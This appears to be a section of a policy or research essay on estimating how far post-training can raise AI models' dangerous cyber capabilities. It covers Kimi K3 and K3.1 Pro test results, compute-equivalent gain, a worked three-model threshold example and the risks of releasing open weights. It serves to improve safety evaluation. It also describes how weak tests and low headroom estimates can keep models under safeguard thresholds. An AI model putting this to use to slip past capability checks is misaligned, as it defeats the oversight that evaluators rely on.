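Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, so the improvement did not come from a larger pretraining run. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot removed security material from mid-training and reinforcement learning but kept general coding tasks. Hacking ability had risen steadily as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it.

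This points towards general skill at coding and long tasks, but does not show that such skill is enough by itself. K3's pretraining may have included plenty of text about hacking, which later training made easier to use. General coding practice also overlaps with hacking, since both require reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails. And a filter for security material will miss some of it.

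Moonshot reports figures for K3 as it was, K3 with more general training, and K3 with both general and security training. Figures for K3 with security training alone would have helped to settle the question. Security training added 9.5 points on top of the general training, but it might have added far more, or almost nothing, without the general training. As with tuning and scaffolds, how much of the gain is credited to each kind of training depends on the order in which the developer adds them.

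An earlier test of K3 had suggested that specialised training mattered more. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, British and American government testers found that K3 could not take full control in any of 41 tasks on the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered a possible explanation. The White House had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Because Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, K3 could have learned general skills from those outputs without learning to hack.

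A lack of hacking examples is less convincing as the whole explanation because K3.1 Pro's score rose so far after Moonshot had removed them. However, the two tests are different, and K3.1 Pro might still do badly on the browser tasks. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss also fits the view that general skill matters most, since 264 hacking challenges could not make up for poor time management and clumsy tool use. An evaluator estimating headroom in cybersecurity should therefore consider general post-training as well as hacking practice.

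K3 also shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by NIST, the American standards agency, gives 27 July as the deadline for releasing K3's weights. Less than three months later, Moonshot had gained 48 more points from the same starting model, and 57 without the cuts. Few outsiders could have paid for that much reinforcement learning, but they did not need to, because Moonshot announced that it would also publish the improved model's weights.

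### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 10 points on one test may represent far more progress than 10 points on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training computation to get the same rise in score. They found that most of the prompting, tool, scaffolding and tuning methods they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

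If a model's score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in training computation, an improvement of g points has

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g / s)

When s is 15, a gain of 3 points is equivalent to using 1.6 times the computation, and a gain of 20 points to using about 22 times. The formula also converts computation into points. If new tuning methods had the same effect as tripling the computation every six months, they would add 15 × log₁₀ 3, or about 7 points, in that time.

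The 2023 figures describe models that are now very old. In the later equal-preparation experiments, 64,000 practice examples let older models beat guessing on MMLU with about 17 times less computation than they otherwise needed. Much of that gain came from familiarity with the format, so it would be a mistake to assume the same factor for a dangerous skill.

The unit works poorly when a model lacks a piece of knowledge, because a larger model trained on the same data would lack it too. In Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models, for example, the correlation for mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.071 as computation rose 375-fold, and the largest model was still 0.124 behind its unfiltered counterpart. At that rate, the filtered model would have needed roughly 30,000 times as much computation to catch up. Fine-tuning on the missing data achieved about the same result for less than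 $25. A gain of 30,000 is formally correct, but it shows little more than that the developer had left out relevant data.

Compute-equivalent gain is therefore best suited to broad improvements, such as better reinforcement learning, that have much the same effect as a larger training run. For a model trained on filtered data, the evaluator gets a more useful figure by restoring the missing data and measuring the score again.

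### Three models and one threshold

In this invented example, a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that reaches 50 on a test of a hazardous skill. Model A scores 38 after heavy tuning on related tasks, and further trials barely raise its score. Model B also scores 38, but with light tuning, and its score is still rising. Model C scores 55 on a well-known version of the test and 35 on a version with changed tasks.

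| Model and test | Tested score | High estimate of headroom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 3 | 41 |
| B | 38 | 20 | 58 |
| C, familiar tasks | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| C, changed tasks | 35 | 5 | 40 |

Someone going by tested scores alone would restrict only C. With headroom added, B needs the safeguards now and A still does not, while C might be a false alarm.

To find out, the developer has to check whether the changed tasks are simply harder. Suppose similar models, not specially prepared for either version, score 45 on the familiar tasks and 42 on the changed ones. Then 3 of the 20 points that C lost reflect difficulty, and about 17 reflect familiarity. C's adjusted score is 38, which is below the threshold even with 5 points of headroom. If the similar models had lost 16 points, C's adjusted score would be 51, and the alarm would be justified.

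Until someone makes that comparison, the developer should treat C as having crossed the threshold. The developer can attribute a high score to familiarity and discount it only when the test tasks stand in for the danger, not when the tasks are themselves harmful, such as breaking into a widely used program.

### Deriving the rule

The high estimate of headroom follows from comparing the cost of the two possible mistakes. Call the threshold T and the tested score S. The model crosses before the next assessment if its headroom exceeds T − S, and p is the chance of that. Let c be the cost of the safeguards and L the expected harm if the model crosses without them. If the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth having when

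p × L > c, or p > c / L

Suppose missing a crossing would be 20 times as bad as applying the safeguards. The developer should then act whenever p, the chance of crossing, is above 5%. Equivalently, the developer can add to S a headroom estimate that has only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and act if the total is above T. The estimate should be higher if the potential harm is worse, and lower if the safeguards are less effective, because they would prevent less of the harm. If they would prevent only half of it, the developer should act when p is above 10%.

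For model B, suppose the best guess is 10 points of headroom with a standard deviation of 6, and that the errors follow a bell curve. The high estimate is then 10 + 1.645 × 6, or about 20. A developer who used the best guess instead would get a total of 48 and do nothing, although B has a 37% chance of crossing the threshold. At that probability, the safeguards are worth having even if the harm from a missed crossing is only three times the burden of the safeguards. Model A has a best guess of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so its chance of crossing is practically zero.

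The tested score is uncertain too. On 200 independent tasks, a score of 38% has a standard error of 3.4 points. The variances of independent errors add, so the overall standard deviation for B is √(6² + 3.4²), or 6.9. This raises B's total from 58 to 59, and the same calculation raises A's from 41 to 45. The decisions stay the same, but a test with only 50 tasks would bring A's total to about 51, and the developer would have to protect A only because the test was short.

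### Estimating headroom

The most direct way to estimate headroom is to do the tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Any gain from the tuning then counts toward the tested score, and the remaining headroom covers only what the trial left out. Suppose the developer fine-tunes model B and its score levels off at 44, with a high estimate of 4 more points from better methods later. The total is now 48 instead of 58, and B doesn't need the safeguards yet. If the score is still rising when the practice material runs out, the developer knows the headroom is large but not how large.

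The trial has to combine tuning with a good scaffold, because together they can add far more than the sum of their separate gains.

Developers can also look at how much similar models improved after they were tested. This captures advances that no trial could include, but the record is short and the estimate depends on which models are chosen. K3's rise of at least 48 points would be far too high an estimate for gpt-oss, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. It might be reasonable for another large model with light post-training, if its developer plans a much longer run.

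No estimate gives a true 5% chance, because nobody has hundreds of comparable models to calculate it from, and a single new method can raise many models' scores at once. A developer also has an interest in choosing a low figure. To reduce this problem, a regulator could set a default, such as the largest gain seen in comparable models over the same period, and accept a lower figure only if the developer shows a tuning trial in which the score stopped rising.

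Such a default would also reward careful testing. A developer benefits from a weak test when only the tested score counts. When headroom also counts, the developer has to add more to the score after a weak test, because that test leaves more of the model's ability unmeasured.

### What caution costs

Out of 20 models like B, about 7 would cross the threshold before the next assessment, so protecting all 20 would turn out to be unnecessary for the other 13. The developer would have paid for extra security on those 13, and the models might have refused legitimate questions from biologists or security researchers. Large default estimates would make this worse, especially for small companies that cannot afford a tuning trial. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's own training software and expert data, which few others could match.

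A developer can reserve expensive trials for models near a threshold. If a model scores 5 and no comparable model has gained more than 25 points, a trial is unlikely to change the decision. The developer can also start with measures that cause users little trouble, such as better protection of the weights, and restrict the answers legitimate users get only if a fuller test supports it.

Developers can also test more often, because the rule covers only the time until the next assessment. Suppose the threshold is 50 and a model scores 38. Known methods could add up to 4 points, and new methods could add up to 2 more each month, so the total could reach 48 after three months and 54 after six. A developer who commits to testing again within three months can wait to add the safeguards, but one who tests every six months should add them now. The longest safe interval is (50 − 38 − 4) / 2, or four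 months. This approach works only if the developer can restrict the model quickly when the next test shows that this is necessary.

### Weights that nobody can recall

After publishing weights, a developer can test the model again but can no longer restrict it. The estimate of headroom therefore has to cover as long as the weights remain useful to an attacker, which may be years. The model in the last example could gain up to 2 extra points a month, so it could cross the threshold after four months. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the open release of almost any model close to a threshold, as well as many that are now far below it.

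That would be a serious loss, because open weights let outside researchers study a model and let companies run it on their own computers. According to Maier, Moonshot also argues that they help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Defences may also improve. If software makers fix most of the flaws a model can find today, the same score will be less dangerous in two years, and the threshold could reasonably rise.

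Developers of open models often argue that a release adds little risk if similar models are already available. This was part of OpenAI's case for gpt-oss. Moonshot could make a similar argument, since Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, higher than the released K3.1 Pro's 81%. The argument is sound within limits, because withholding a model doesn't protect anyone from an equally capable one that anyone can download.

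However, the comparison should include the room for improvement in both models. Moonshot's uncut version scored 90.5%, so someone who could repeat the missing training might gain about 9.5 points and overtake the current V4.1-Flash. V4.1-Flash may also have room to improve, which Moonshot's figures don't show.

A series of small improvements can also cross a threshold even if no single release appears to. If the best open model scores 38 and each new one improves on the last by 3 points, the fourth release reaches 50, though each developer could truthfully say its model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds to existing models.

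A developer who wants to publish weights could first offer the model only through its own service for a while. During that time, the developer can still withdraw access and run tuning trials on the weights it plans to publish, while outside testers look for better scaffolds. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Twelve days is enough to find obvious faults, but hardly enough to learn how much more a model can improve, given that the previous version gained 48 points in three months.
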